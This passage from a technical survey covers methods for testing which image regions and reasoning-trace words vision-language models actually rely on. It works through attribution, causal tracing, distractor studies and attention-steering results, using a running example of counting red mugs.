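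The model also held information about the image outside the visible text. Osaka and colleagues took the first 64 tokens of a response and gave the model the same text again, with the question either allowed to attend to the image or blocked from it. They then blocked the rest of the response from attending to the image. With one set of texts, this lowered accuracy by 6 percentage points, from 87 to 81 per cent, when the question could attend to the image, and by 14 points, from 80 to 66 per cent, when it could not. Since the text was identical, the difference must have come from vectors that the model had computed earlier.

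These results do not prove that writing the colours made the image unnecessary. The model might have settled on its answer at about the same time as it wrote the colours, and the later tests cover only one model on synthetic pictures. Osaka and colleagues also note that a loss of zero does not show that the model did not use the image, since other routes may compensate.

A similar problem arises if blocking starts too late in the model, because the plate's tokens may already have affected other tokens by the middle layers. *Find the Fungible* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that deletes most visual tokens halfway through the language model to save computation. In one example, it deleted the tokens for a tomato that the model had been asked to count, and the count was still correct. In another, it deleted the tokens for the trees that a question was about, and the answer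 did not change. These are selected examples, but they show why a researcher should begin blocking in the first layer.

### Influential tokens outside the target

Researchers often judge an attention map by how much of it falls inside a box around the relevant object. Causal tracing raises doubts about this. S and colleagues began with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text such as "the lady with the blue shirt". They compared three runs:

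1. a clean run with the original image
2. a corrupted run with noise added to the image
3. a patched run with the noisy image, in which they restored the vector of one visual token at one layer from the clean run.

The causal contribution of the restored token is

$$\Gamma=\frac{s_{\text{patch}}-s_{\text{corr}}}{s_{\text{clean}}-s_{\text{corr}}}$$

where *s* is the matching score in each run. If the clean score is 0.30, the noisy score is 0.20 and restoring a token brings it back to 0.27, that token contributes 0.7.

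Across 100 examples, the correlation between a token's contribution and its overlap with the target's box was only 0.062. In larger models such as LLaVA-1.5 and DeepSeek-VL, it ranged from about −0.02 to 0.09, depending on the model and the type of corruption. Some of the most influential tokens did not overlap the box.

However, the study's measure understates the overlap between a patch and the target box. It divides the area they share by the total area they cover together, so a patch that lies inside a box the size of 20 patches scores only 1/20, or 0.05. The paper's main example of a mismatch is a token with a contribution of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049, but this token could have been entirely inside the target. The share of the patch that lies inside the box would be a clearer measure.

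The correlation would also be low if only a few tokens mattered. Suppose an image has 100 patches, the box covers 20 of them, and a single token inside the box makes the entire contribution. The correlation between contribution and being in the box is then only 0.20, even though that token is in the right place. The reported correlations are lower still, so some mismatch is likely, but S and colleagues describe their evidence on larger models as preliminary.

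An image token outside the target's box may still hold information about the target, so a map that correctly shows which tokens the model used could score badly against the box. A map can also score well and be wrong, for example if it highlights the red mugs when the model based its answer on the plate. Overlap with a box measures whether a map agrees with a person's idea of the relevant region, so it cannot replace changing the region and checking how the model's answer responds.

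### Attribution along every path

Blocking or removing each region separately requires running the model many times. An attribution method instead estimates every input token's contribution at once and gives each token a score. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced VTRACE, a three-stage attribution method for models that write a reasoning trace.

The first stage scores every pair of tokens. For an earlier token *i* and a later token *j*, the score is

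$$W_{ij}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{\left[\sum_{h}a_{ji}^{(l,h)}\,\tilde f_i^{(l,h)}\cdot\Delta_j^{(l)}\right]_+}{\lVert\Delta_j^{(l)}\rVert}$$

Here *a* is the attention weight, and Δ is the total change that attention makes to token *j* in layer *l*. The vector *f̃* is what token *i* can pass on through head *h*, minus the average for tokens of the same kind (image or text). The dot product is large if token *i* pushes token *j* in the direction that *j* actually moved, so a large attention weight alone is not enough for a high score. The plus sign means that negative results become zero.

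The second stage adds up all the paths from one token to another. Suppose that the plate has a direct score of 0.02 for the answer "4", but also influences it through the words "red" and "items" in the reasoning trace. With invented scores, the paths are:

| Path | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Plate → "4" | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Plate → "red" → "4" | 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Plate → "items" → "4" | 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.15 |
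| Plate → "red" → "items" → "4" | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Total | | 0.42 |

The direct score misses nearly all of the plate's influence. A real response has far too many paths to list, but a matrix calculation gives the total. If *Ŵ* holds the pairwise scores, rescaled so that the largest is 1, then

$$R=\hat W+\hat W^2+\hat W^3+\dots=(I-\hat W)^{-1}-I$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. The first term covers direct paths, the second covers paths through one other token, and so on. The series ends because information can only move forward through the text.

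In one of the paper's examples, an officer's cap was important to the answer. The cap ranked 164th out of 176 image patches by direct contributions alone, 51st by the strongest path, and second by the sum of all paths.

A token's score then combines what it passes on to the chosen output with what it received from earlier tokens. This may favour visual tokens late in the sequence, because more tokens come before them. Comparing the plate's score in the original photograph with its score in a mirrored or rearranged version could reveal this bias.

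The third stage makes image and text scores comparable. When a model correctly counted two dogs, two older methods put no image patches among the ten most important tokens, and ranked option letters and punctuation above them. VTRACE measures how far the log-probability of the response falls when it masks the image, the text or both, and divides the joint effect between them:

$$\phi_{\text{image}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(D_{\text{image}}+D_{\text{both}}-D_{\text{text}}\right)$$

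If the falls are 2 for the image, 3 for the text and 6 for both, the image's part is 2.5 out of 6, or 42 per cent. VTRACE then rescales the image scores so that they make up 42 per cent of the total. In the dog example, this brought seven image patches into the top ten. The rescaling does not change the order of the patches, so it cannot help decide between the plate and a red mug.

### Insertion and deletion tests

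Researchers have no ground truth for which parts of the input a model really used, so they often test attributions by insertion and deletion. In a deletion test, they remove the highest-ranked parts of the input first and record how quickly the original response becomes less likely. An insertion test starts with everything removed and restores the parts in the same order.

The invented deletion test below compares two maps of the mug photograph. The likelihood is 1 for the original image and 0 when every region is blurred.

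| Regions blurred | Map that ranks the plate first | Map that ranks the window first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Area under the curve | 0.23 | 0.59 |

A smaller area is better for deletion, because it means the map ranked the important regions near the top. For insertion, a larger area is better.

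Yuan and colleagues divided the visual tokens into 20 groups by rank and blurred or restored one group at a time. On MMStar, a set of questions that require the image, VTRACE with Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.600 for insertion, where higher is better, and 0.352 for deletion, where lower is better. The best of seven other methods scored 0.563 and 0.384, and attention rollout scored 0.539 and 0.439. Across six benchmarks, VTRACE improved on the strongest alternatives by an average of 6.8 per cent for insertion and 9.3 per cent for deletion. When the researchers ranked image and text tokens together, the improvements were 7.1 and 18.0 per cent.

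Adding up the paths accounted for much of the improvement. In a separate comparison, removing that stage lowered the insertion score for images from 0.631 to 0.578. VTRACE also did better than the alternatives when the model's answer was wrong, with a deletion score of 0.398 compared with 0.424, although its advantage was smaller than for correct answers. The result for wrong answers matters because a miscount is one of them.

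The scores show that VTRACE ranks regions better than the other methods, but not that any particular bright patch is correct. Blurring also may not remove all the evidence, because a blurred red mug is still a red shape and the model may still count it. After several steps the whole picture looks unnatural, so the response may become unlikely for reasons unrelated to the regions that the map ranked highest.

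### Searching for the regions that matter

EAGLE, a method that Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, does not use attention at all. It divides the image into small regions, shows the model different combinations of them, and measures the probability of a chosen word or phrase. Each set of regions *S* receives the score

$$F(S)=p(\text{word}\mid S)+\left[1-p(\text{word}\mid\text{image without }S)\right]$$

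The first part is high if the regions are sufficient for the word, and the second is high if they are necessary. Including sufficiency helps when evidence is redundant, such as when the question is whether there is a red mug and the image shows three.

For a count, most of the score comes from the second part. If only the plate were visible, the probability of "4" would be very low, perhaps 0.02. If removing the plate lowers the probability of "4" to 0.15, the plate's score is 0.02 + (1 − 0.15) = 0.87. A blue mug whose removal leaves the probability at 0.59 might score 0.01 + (1 − 0.59) = 0.42.

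EAGLE ranks regions by adding the most useful one at each step. The number of runs needed is about half the square of the number of regions, so 50 regions require 1,275 runs. On captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, EAGLE took 258 seconds per image, compared with 15 and 36 seconds for two other methods, but used less than half as much memory. It scored 0.597 for insertion, where higher is better, and 0.455 for deletion, where lower is better, compared with the other methods' best scores of 0.530 and 0.517. Part of this advantage arises because EAGLE searches for regions that raise the probability when shown and lower it when removed, which is almost exactly what the two tests measure.

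The method has also located regions that led models to report absent objects, and removing a few of these regions corrected the answers. This is closer to what the mug example requires than a comparison with a box is, because it identifies a region by its effect on the mistake.

### Regions behind a passing mention

VTRACE can trace a single word or a complete response, but its main tests score the complete response. A map can therefore score well by highlighting things that have nothing to do with the final answer. Suppose the model writes "The mugs are beside a bright window. There are 4 red mugs." Blurring the window makes the word "window" much less likely, which makes the whole response less likely. A map that highlights the window would score well, which is right if the aim is to explain every word, but the window may have played no part in the count.

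The table uses invented drops in log-probability to show how this could affect the ranking. The first column of numbers covers the whole response, and the other two cover only the final answers to two questions about the photograph.

| Region blurred | Whole response | "4", for the number of red mugs | "2", for the number of blue mugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One red mug | 1.79 | 1.79 | 0.03 |
| Red plate | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.02 |
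| One blue mug | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.90 |
| Window | 2.42 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

When the whole response is scored, the window ranks first because blurring it lowers the probability of the word "window" from 0.90 to 0.10, which adds 2.20 to the drop. When only the "4" is scored, the window's effect falls to 0.22, and comparing the two questions shows that this remaining effect is not specific to red mugs. The plate affects only the count of red mugs, as expected if the model had counted it as a red mug. None of the studies above ran this comparison, but either VTRACE or EAGLE could be used for it because both can score a chosen word.

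Scoring only the final answer can hide an object's effect on the count, because insertion and deletion tests normally keep the model's earlier text fixed. If that text already lists "a mug, a mug, a mug and a plate", blurring the plate will lower the probability of the word "plate" in the list but may hardly affect the "4" that follows. The plate would then look irrelevant to the count. To avoid this, a researcher can remove the plate from the image and let the model write a new response from the beginning. If the answer changes only when the model rewrites its text, the plate affected the count through the words in the reasoning trace.

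## Words that mention the image without supporting the answer

Suppose a model answers the question about the red mugs correctly with the reasoning trace "There are three red mugs on the table. There are also two blue mugs. The answer is 3." The second sentence depends on the photograph, as a passing mention of the window would, but the answer follows from the first sentence alone.

### How much a word depends on the image

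Visual dependency is a measure of how much the prediction of a generated word changes when a researcher removes the image. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens See Equally*, use it in a training method called perception-grounded policy optimization. They compute it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$S_t=\sum_{v}p_t(v)\,\log\frac{p_t(v)}{p^{\varnothing}_t(v)}$$

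Here *p_t(v)* is the probability that the next word is *v*, given the image, the question and the text so far, and *p^∅_t(v)* is the probability given only the question and the same text.

The invented numbers below are for the word after "There are also two", if the model had only three words to choose from.

| Next word | With the image | Without the image |
|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.90 | 0.10 |
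| green | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| white | 0.05 | 0.80 |

The visual dependency at this point is 1.80. For the next word, "mugs", it might be only 0.01, because the model could predict "mugs" from the question and the first sentence.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Where It Matters*, look only at the word the model wrote and measure how much the image raised its log-probability. For "blue", the result is ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20. This is the same calculation as the drop in log-probability for an altered region, with the whole image as the region. The result is negative when the image makes the word less likely, as might happen if a model writes that a bird has two legs when the picture shows three. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, so it doesn't distinguish words that the image makes more likely from words that it makes less likely.

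Both studies found that most words depend very little on the image. Ye and colleagues examined traces that Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrote for maths problems with diagrams. Numbers, geometric terms, verbs and adjectives depended more on the image, on average, than other words, as did words that GPT-5 had labelled impossible to infer without the image. This fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that attention to the image peaks when a model names the fruit in a photograph.

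In image captions, words for things in the picture scored higher than words for things the model had invented. This suggests that the invented words came more from the model's language habits than from the picture. But these are averages, and a high score does not show that a particular word is true. If a model attended to the red plate and wrote "a fourth red mug", the word "fourth" would depend on the image and still be wrong.

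### Dependence without support

In the trace about the mugs, "blue" has a high visual dependency but does not support the count of red mugs, because the model had already written that there were three. The same word could be essential in a trace such as "There are five mugs and two of them are blue, so three are red." Its visual dependency could be just as high in both traces, because the formula only measures what the model needed to predict the word, not how the model used it afterwards.

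A word can also state the answer and have almost no visual dependency. The final "3" is an example, because the model can take the number from its own first sentence.

A researcher could test whether the sentence about blue mugs supported the answer by deleting it and letting the model finish the trace. The researcher would also need to block attention to the image from that point, or the model could recover the missing information by attending to it again. In the first trace, the answer should stay at 3. In the second, deleting "and two of them are blue, so three are red" leaves only the total number of mugs, so the model would probably answer 5 or guess.

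Training methods that reward visual dependency can also reward words that mention the image without supporting the answer. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a question, and training makes the better ones more likely. The usual method gives every word in a correct response the same credit. Ye and colleagues reduce the credit for words with low visual dependency and raise it for words with high dependency, by up to a factor of three before rescaling. If the mug trace earned a reward, "blue" would receive extra credit along with "three", even though only "three" helped the model reach the answer.

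### Hiding only the evidence

*Faithful-MR1* (2026) uses the same divergence but hides only the regions that annotators or software have marked as relevant to the question. The table uses invented values to show how hiding only those regions would change the scores in the mug trace.

| Word | Whole image hidden | Only the red mugs hidden |
|---|---|---|
| "three" | 2.20 | 2.00 |
| "blue" | 1.80 | 0.04 |
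| "table" | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| "3", in the final answer | 0.02 | 0.02 |

When only the red mugs are hidden, the scores for "blue" and "table" fall almost to zero. "Three" keeps a high score because the model needs to see the red mugs to predict it. Hiding only the red mugs comes closer to measuring which words depend on the evidence, but it still doesn't measure whether those words support the answer. In "The red mugs have white handles", the word "white" depends on the red mugs but doesn't support the count.

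The method also needs a box around the evidence for every question, and the training set for *Faithful-MR1* has boxes for 19,200 examples. Deciding what to box can be difficult. If only the red mugs had boxes, "blue" would score close to zero even in the trace that subtracts the blue mugs from the total. And if the model wrongly counted the plate, hiding the red mugs would not reveal the error, because the plate would have no box. The method is therefore better at showing whether a model used the right regions than at finding the wrong region behind a mistake.

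*Faithful-MR1* uses these scores to reward correct responses in which the words that depend on the evidence attend to the image more than twice as much as the other words. An earlier training stage teaches a special token to attend to the boxes. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the complete method averaged 51.3 per cent on seven benchmarks, compared with 47.9 per cent for training on correct answers alone and 49.5 per cent for a method that weights words by their dependency on the image. The ranking was the same with the smaller 3B model, where the averages were 43.9, 39.6 and 40.8 per cent respectively. But only *Faithful-MR1* used the boxes in an earlier stage, so the comparison does not show how much hiding the evidence contributed.

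The paper also compared how fully different models described the relevant evidence with how faithfully they used it. Models that described more of the evidence tended to use it less faithfully, and accuracy was more closely related to faithful use than to the amount of evidence described. A longer and more accurate description of the mugs therefore might not lead to a better count.

### Misread details in correct answers

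A trace can contain false statements about the image and still end with the right answer. *GRIT* (Cho, Bae and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chart of industries in which health care has the largest share. The model misread every percentage but ranked health care first, so its answer was correct.

To find out how common this is, they collected 600 correct responses by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, split equally among four kinds of task. They counted an image as text-rich if it contained at least 200 characters, and a task as reasoning if it took at least two steps. They used GPT-5 to look for misread visual details in each trace, and people then checked its judgements.

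| Task | Correct responses with a misread detail |
|---|---|
| Reasoning, much text in the image | 35.3% |
| Reasoning, little text | 14.0% |
| Recognition, little text | 10.7% |
| Recognition, much text | 4.7% |

The figure for recognition in text-rich images is low because the sample includes only responses with correct answers. If the question asks for one number from a chart and the model misreads it, the answer is wrong and the response is left out. In a reasoning task, the model may describe many numbers that the answer does not need, and it can misread those and still answer correctly. In the mug example, a trace that ended "There are also two green mugs" would still give the correct count of red mugs even if its count of green ones was wrong.

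On average, the model gave the image less attention for misread words than for other words, and spread that attention more widely. Cho and colleagues measured this in five attention heads, which they chose because those heads gave the image a lot of attention and shifted between regions from word to word.

Cho and colleagues used the pattern to decide which words to leave out of training. In each correct response, their filter selects the half of the words with the least attention to the image, then removes the half of those with the most scattered attention. Apart from a few protected symbols, it therefore removes about a quarter of the words in every correct response, whether or not the response contains a mistake. Many of these must be harmless words such as "therefore", which don't need information from the image. Cho and colleagues describe the filter as approximate. It may be useful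 for training, but it would be a poor way to pick out false statements.

### Words that precede a wrong answer

Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation*, looked for similar signs in wrong answers. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B 100 questions, 128 times each, and obtained 5,995 correct and 6,805 incorrect responses. They estimated visual dependency by hiding a random 60 per cent of the image patches, and compared it with entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next word:

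$$H_t=-\sum_{v}p_t(v)\,\log p_t(v)$$

In the example above, the image makes "blue" very likely and the entropy is 0.39. Suppose instead that, given the image, the model assigns a probability of 0.49 each to "blue" and "green" and 0.02 to "white". The visual dependency is still high, at 1.48, but the entropy rises to 0.78. The image has made white unlikely without settling whether the mugs are blue or green.

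Words that depended more on the image had lower entropy in correct responses, but in incorrect responses entropy stayed high however much the words depended on the image. Zhang and Liao call this "non-resolving grounding" and interpret it as the model attending to the image without extracting the information it needs. Hard questions could also contribute to the difference, since the model will answer them wrongly more often and be less certain throughout.

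The researchers then used the correct responses to establish the normal range of dependency and entropy for each word. In incorrect responses, 7.64 per cent of words were more than three standard deviations from the normal values. Three annotators classified 200 of these outliers, each from a different response:

- 68.5 per cent were perception errors, in which the model misread the image.
- 18.8 per cent were reasoning errors, in which it misinterpreted what it had read correctly.
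- 3.7 per cent were harmless.

These results suggest that unusual combinations of dependency and uncertainty can help locate mistakes. However, every outlier came from a response already known to be wrong. To measure how well the method picks out errors, annotators would also need to label ordinary words from the same responses. If many of those were errors too, outlier status would do little to distinguish errors from correct words. The labelling also did not cover outliers in responses whose correctness is unknown, where the method would be most useful to a reader.

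### Distractors that enter the trace

The studies discussed so far used unaltered images. Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, added distractors to images and examined how the traces changed. Their dataset, Idis, has two parts. One is built from 4,050 photographs, each with a single prominent object that the model must assign to one of nine classes, such as bird, dog or vehicle. The other uses maths problems with diagrams.

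An image generator added between one and four distractors to each photograph, and people checked the results. The distractors were of three kinds:

- Aligned distractors are typical of the correct class, such as a birdcage near a bird.
- Conflicting distractors are typical of another class, such as a birdcage near a car.
- Irrelevant distractors have no strong link to any of the classes, such as a television or an umbrella.

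In the maths problems, the researchers placed extra figures around the diagram. For a problem about circles, an aligned distractor was another circle, a conflicting one was a quadrilateral, and an irrelevant one was a table of data.

The researchers tested four models that write reasoning traces: Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, Intern-S1-mini and R1-OneVision-7B-RL. Each model answered every question five times. The researchers ranked the five responses by length and calculated accuracy separately at each rank. Hard questions tend to produce longer traces, so ranking within each question prevents them from distorting the comparison.

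Adding distractors lowered accuracy at every trace length but did not make the traces noticeably longer, so a reader could not have used length to tell that the model had been distracted. Accuracy on the photographs fell further with each additional distractor, while the first distractor caused most of the loss on the maths problems. Larger distractors also reduced accuracy more.

Adding irrelevant sentences to the text of the maths problems lengthened the traces and lowered accuracy, as earlier work had found for text-only models. Handwritten expressions placed inside the image, like the visual distractors, lowered accuracy without lengthening the trace much. The effect therefore depended more on whether the distraction was in the image or the prompt than on whether it consisted of words.

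The kind of distractor mattered too. For Qwen3-VL with four distractors in a photograph, conflicting objects caused the largest loss and aligned ones caused little or none. An aligned distractor points to the correct class, so it could influence a model that still answers correctly. In the maths problems, irrelevant tables did the most harm, perhaps because they least resembled what usually appears beside a geometry diagram.

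The photographs without distractors were smaller and had not passed through the image generator, so part of the difference between zero distractors and one could come from the editing. The comparison between one distractor and four does not have this problem.

### What the share of distractor details shows

Bae and colleagues used another language model to list the visual details in each trace and link each one to the target or to a distractor. In a trace about a dog beside a tyre, "floppy ears" would belong to the target and "black rubber" to the distractor. If six details describe the dog and two describe the tyre, the distractor's share of the details is 25 per cent.

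Adding distractors left the total number of details about the same but raised the share that described distractors, so these were replacing details of the target. For Qwen3-VL with conflicting distractors, accuracy was above 97 per cent when this share was under 20 per cent, and close to zero when it was over 50 per cent. In the maths problems, accuracy fell to zero once the share passed 40 per cent.

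A strong correlation is not surprising here, because writing about the tyre might lead the model to answer "vehicle", and a model that was already going to answer "vehicle" would also write mainly about the tyre.

To help decide between these explanations, the researchers blocked attention from the final answer to words in the trace. Accuracy rose when they blocked the words about distractors and fell when they blocked the words about the target. The words therefore affected the answer and did not just justify a choice the model had already made. But the error may have started earlier, if the model misjudged which object the question was about and described the tyre as a result.

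The thresholds of 20 and 50 per cent should not be applied to counting. In Idis, the model classifies one main object, so details of other objects rarely help. In the mug photograph, a model reasoning carefully might describe both blue mugs and the plate to exclude them. Half of the details in its trace could then be about distractors even though the count was correct. The share of details about distractors does not measure whether the model included a distractor in the total, which is what matters in counting.

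Bae and colleagues also tried a simple prompt that told the models to identify the main object first and reason only from its features. Accuracy rose by 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points on the Idis photographs and by 1.8 to 4.0 points on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading land or water backgrounds. The distractors' share of the details also fell, which supports the link between that share and accuracy, but the gains were small. The researchers present the prompt as a check on their explanation, not as a solution. It would need rewording for the mug question, which has three target objects and no main one.

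### References that a reader can check

A reader can't tell from the phrase "three red mugs" which three objects the model counted. If the trace gave each mug's position, the reader could see whether the model had counted the plate as one of them.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Visual Grounding*, trained Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to write traces in which it names an important object and then gives a point inside it or a box around it. For example, when asked which blue object was closest to a brown chair, the model gave a box for a blue mug and another for the chair, because it needed the chair's position to judge the distance.

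For training, the researchers used software that outlines objects to obtain the correct positions. They then rewarded the model for correct answers and, in some versions, for accurate references. For points, the reward is

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

where *TP* is the number of target objects that received a point, *FP* is the number of extra points and *FN* is the number of target objects without one. If the model lists four points for "red mugs" and one is on the plate, the score is 6/7, or 0.86. Two points on the same mug count as one correct point and one extra, so the formula penalises double counting as well.

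The table shows accuracy on two counting benchmarks.

| Version of Gemma 3 4B | TallyBench | CountQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.3% | 9.9% |
| Trained to reason without positions | 21.7% | 4.3% |
| Boxes | 37.2% | 10.7% |
| Boxes, with a reward for accuracy | 38.8% | 11.2% |
| Points | 39.0% | 12.3% |
| Points, with a reward for accuracy | 39.3% | 11.7% |

Points worked slightly better than boxes, which makes sense because counting requires telling objects apart but not knowing their exact outlines. Comparing against the version that reasoned without positions exaggerates the benefit of giving positions, because that version's responses kept getting shorter during training and it ended up worse than the original model. The best versions scored 6.0 points higher than the original on TallyBench and 2.5 higher on CountQA. Rewarding the model for accurate points made almost no difference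 to its counts.

References that match none of the listed objects also have no effect on the reward. Zhang and colleagues designed it this way because the list may leave out something useful, such as an object that the model needs to rule out. A trace can therefore mark the window and both blue mugs without lowering its reward. A reader can confirm that each mark is on the right object, but must still work out whether the object matters to the question.

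### Marking objects while counting

Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, tested whether marking helps models with no special training for it. The model gives coordinates, and a program draws numbered tags there and returns the picture. The program cannot recognise objects, so the model alone decides where each tag goes. The model can then add tags or answer, with up to six such steps.

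The table shows the accuracy of nine models, in per cent, without and with tags. The pointing error is the typical distance between a correct tag and the centre of its object, in thousandths of the image's shorter side. An asterisk marks a change unlikely to be due to chance.

| Model | Pointing error | Dot pictures | Red discs among blue | Photographs of 2–10 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.6 | 100 → 94 | 100 → 100 | 89 → 87 |
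| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 5.1 | 36 → 50* | 31 → 63 | 71 → 71 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 8.7 | 48 → 36 | 38 → 56 | 66 → 79* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.7 | 96 → 96 | 100 → 100 | 92 → 90 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 11.9 | 52 → 38* | 25 → 19 | 62 → 58 |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.4 | 54 → 28* | 50 → 0 | 59 → 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.9 | 72 → 62 | 75 → 75 | 74 → 82 |
| Grok 4.20 | 34.1 | 66 → 50* | 50 → 25 | 74 → 76 |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.4 | 48 → 18* | 50 → 19 | 67 → 66 |

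On dot pictures, tags reliably improved one model's accuracy and reliably reduced that of four others. On photographs with few objects, only Qwen3-VL-32B improved reliably. On a third set, photographs with 8 to 80 objects, tags made no reliable difference to any model. Listing coordinates without seeing the tags was at least as accurate as using the tags in 11 of 15 comparisons.

Jia and colleagues conclude that marking helps only models that can point precisely. The results on the dot pictures mostly fit this, since the model whose score rose points precisely and three of the four whose scores fell do not. The results on the photographs fit less well. Grok 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 point poorly but scored eight or nine points higher with tags, though either gain could be due to chance.

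The red and blue discs are the closest match to the mug question, because the model has to leave out objects of the right shape but the wrong colour. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite went from 5 correct answers on 16 pictures to 10, while GPT-5 mini went from 8 to 3. The Grok models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were tested on fewer of these pictures, so one picture can change their scores a lot.

Even when tags do not improve the answer, they can show how a count went wrong. Jia and colleagues compared the tags with the true positions and looked for four outcomes: a tag on a target, a second tag on the same target, a tag on something else, and a target without a tag. If a model answers 4 for the mug photograph, a second tag on one mug would indicate double counting, and a tag on the plate would indicate a selection error. Their scheme does not distinguish a tag on the plate from one on bare table,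 so a reader would need to check the picture.

In the crowded photographs, both Gemini models missed objects far more often than they tagged them twice. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite missed 38 of every 100 objects and tagged about 4 twice, while Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 29 and tagged about 2 twice. Qwen3-VL-32B repeated tags more often, with about 30 repeats for every 100 objects across the dot pictures and crowded photographs.

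The tags explain an answer only if the model used them. Grok 4.5's answer matched its number of tags 37 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 mini's did 65 per cent of the time. When the two differed, the answer was usually closer to the true number, so the model must have had other information about it.

In a more direct test, the researchers secretly removed a correct tag or added one to an untagged object before returning the picture. After a removal, Gemini 3.7 Flash replaced the missing tag in 84 per cent of cases and usually answered with the number of tags then visible. But a model that had estimated the number beforehand could do the same, because replacing the tag restores the original total. The evidence is clearer for Qwen3-VL-8B, which never started over after the researchers added a tag. Its answer matched the number of visible tags at least 97 per cent of the time, so it was reading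 the count from the tags.

The same may not be true of a stronger model. In another test on dot pictures, models could place only one tag at a time but had enough steps to tag every dot. Gemini 3.7 Flash left 68 per cent of the dots untagged but gave the correct number for 85 per cent of the pictures. Most of its tags were accurate, but it cannot have based its count on them alone.

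## Whether correcting attention corrects the answer

If a model answers 4 because it gave too much attention to the red plate, moving that attention to the red mugs should change the answer to 3. Several groups have tried this, by changing attention weights while a model runs or by training it to attend to particular regions. Most of the gains are small, and some may not depend on which regions the researchers chose.

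### What a change in accuracy would show

An improvement would suggest that the model had been giving the red mugs too little attention, but it could have other causes. The boost also supplies the mugs' location, which might correct a mistake that began elsewhere. It is also possible that any disturbance would help by making the model less likely to give its usual answer. A researcher can check for this by applying the same boost to a region that should not matter, such as a patch of bare table.

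| Boost to the red mugs | Same boost to bare table | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | No effect | The model benefits from attending more to the mugs |
| Helps | Helps as much | The gain does not depend on where the attention goes |
| No effect | No effect | Attention was not the problem, or the method missed the heads that matter |
| Harms | Harms | Changing the attention weights disrupts the model |

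A null result would not prove that attention was irrelevant. Information about the plate may already have reached the answer through earlier words, so changing attention at the final "4" would come too late. Average accuracy can also hide an effect. If a boost corrects 10 answers out of 100 and makes 8 correct ones wrong, accuracy rises by only 2 percentage points, even though at least 18 answers changed.

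### An early warning

The idea of training models on human attention is older than current vision-language models. *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (2016) collected maps of where people looked to answer questions about photographs, and suggested using them for training. Maps from the most accurate model of the time had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the human maps. Saliency maps made without using the question had a higher correlation, 0.49, but mainly because people tend to look at the centre of a picture. They matched poorly once the researchers controlled for this tendency.

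In 2019, Selvaraju and colleagues introduced HINT, a method for fine-tuning a question-answering model with human attention maps. Accuracy improved, seemingly because the model had learned to use the right regions.

Shrestha and colleagues tested this explanation in *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) by reversing the maps. If people gave a region an importance of *s*, from 0 to 1, they trained the model with 1 − *s*, so a red mug scored 0.9 would get 0.1 and a patch of table scored 0.1 would get 0.9. The results were within 0.3 per cent of those with the correct maps. The same was true of SCR, a related method that used written explanations. The gains therefore did not necessarily come from attending to relevant regions.

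The model in these experiments was much simpler than current vision-language models, so newer methods may not have the same problem. But the result shows why higher accuracy after training on the right regions is not enough evidence that those regions mattered.

### More attention to the image or to the right objects

Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, changed attention inside the language model while it was counting. Most of their methods multiply each weight by a factor *c* and then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again:

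$$\tilde a_{ij}=\frac{c_j\,a_{ij}}{\sum_k c_k\,a_{ik}}$$

The methods differ in which weights they change:

- Amplify doubles the weight of every visual token.
- Suppress halves the weight of every visual token.
- Focus reduces the weights of all other tokens to almost zero.
- Balance multiplies the visual weights by 0.4/*r*, where *r* is the image's current share of the attention.
- Object masks double the weights of visual tokens that cover objects. Some versions also halve the weights of the background.

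The table applies these methods to an invented attention head. The last row adds a boost to the red mugs alone, which Sengupta and colleagues did not test.

| Method | Text | Red mugs | Blue mugs | Red plate | Background | Red mugs ÷ plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 3 |
| Amplify | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 3 |
| Suppress | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 3 |
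| Focus | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 3 |
| Balance | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 3 |
| Object masks, background halved | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 3 |
| Red mugs doubled | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 6 |

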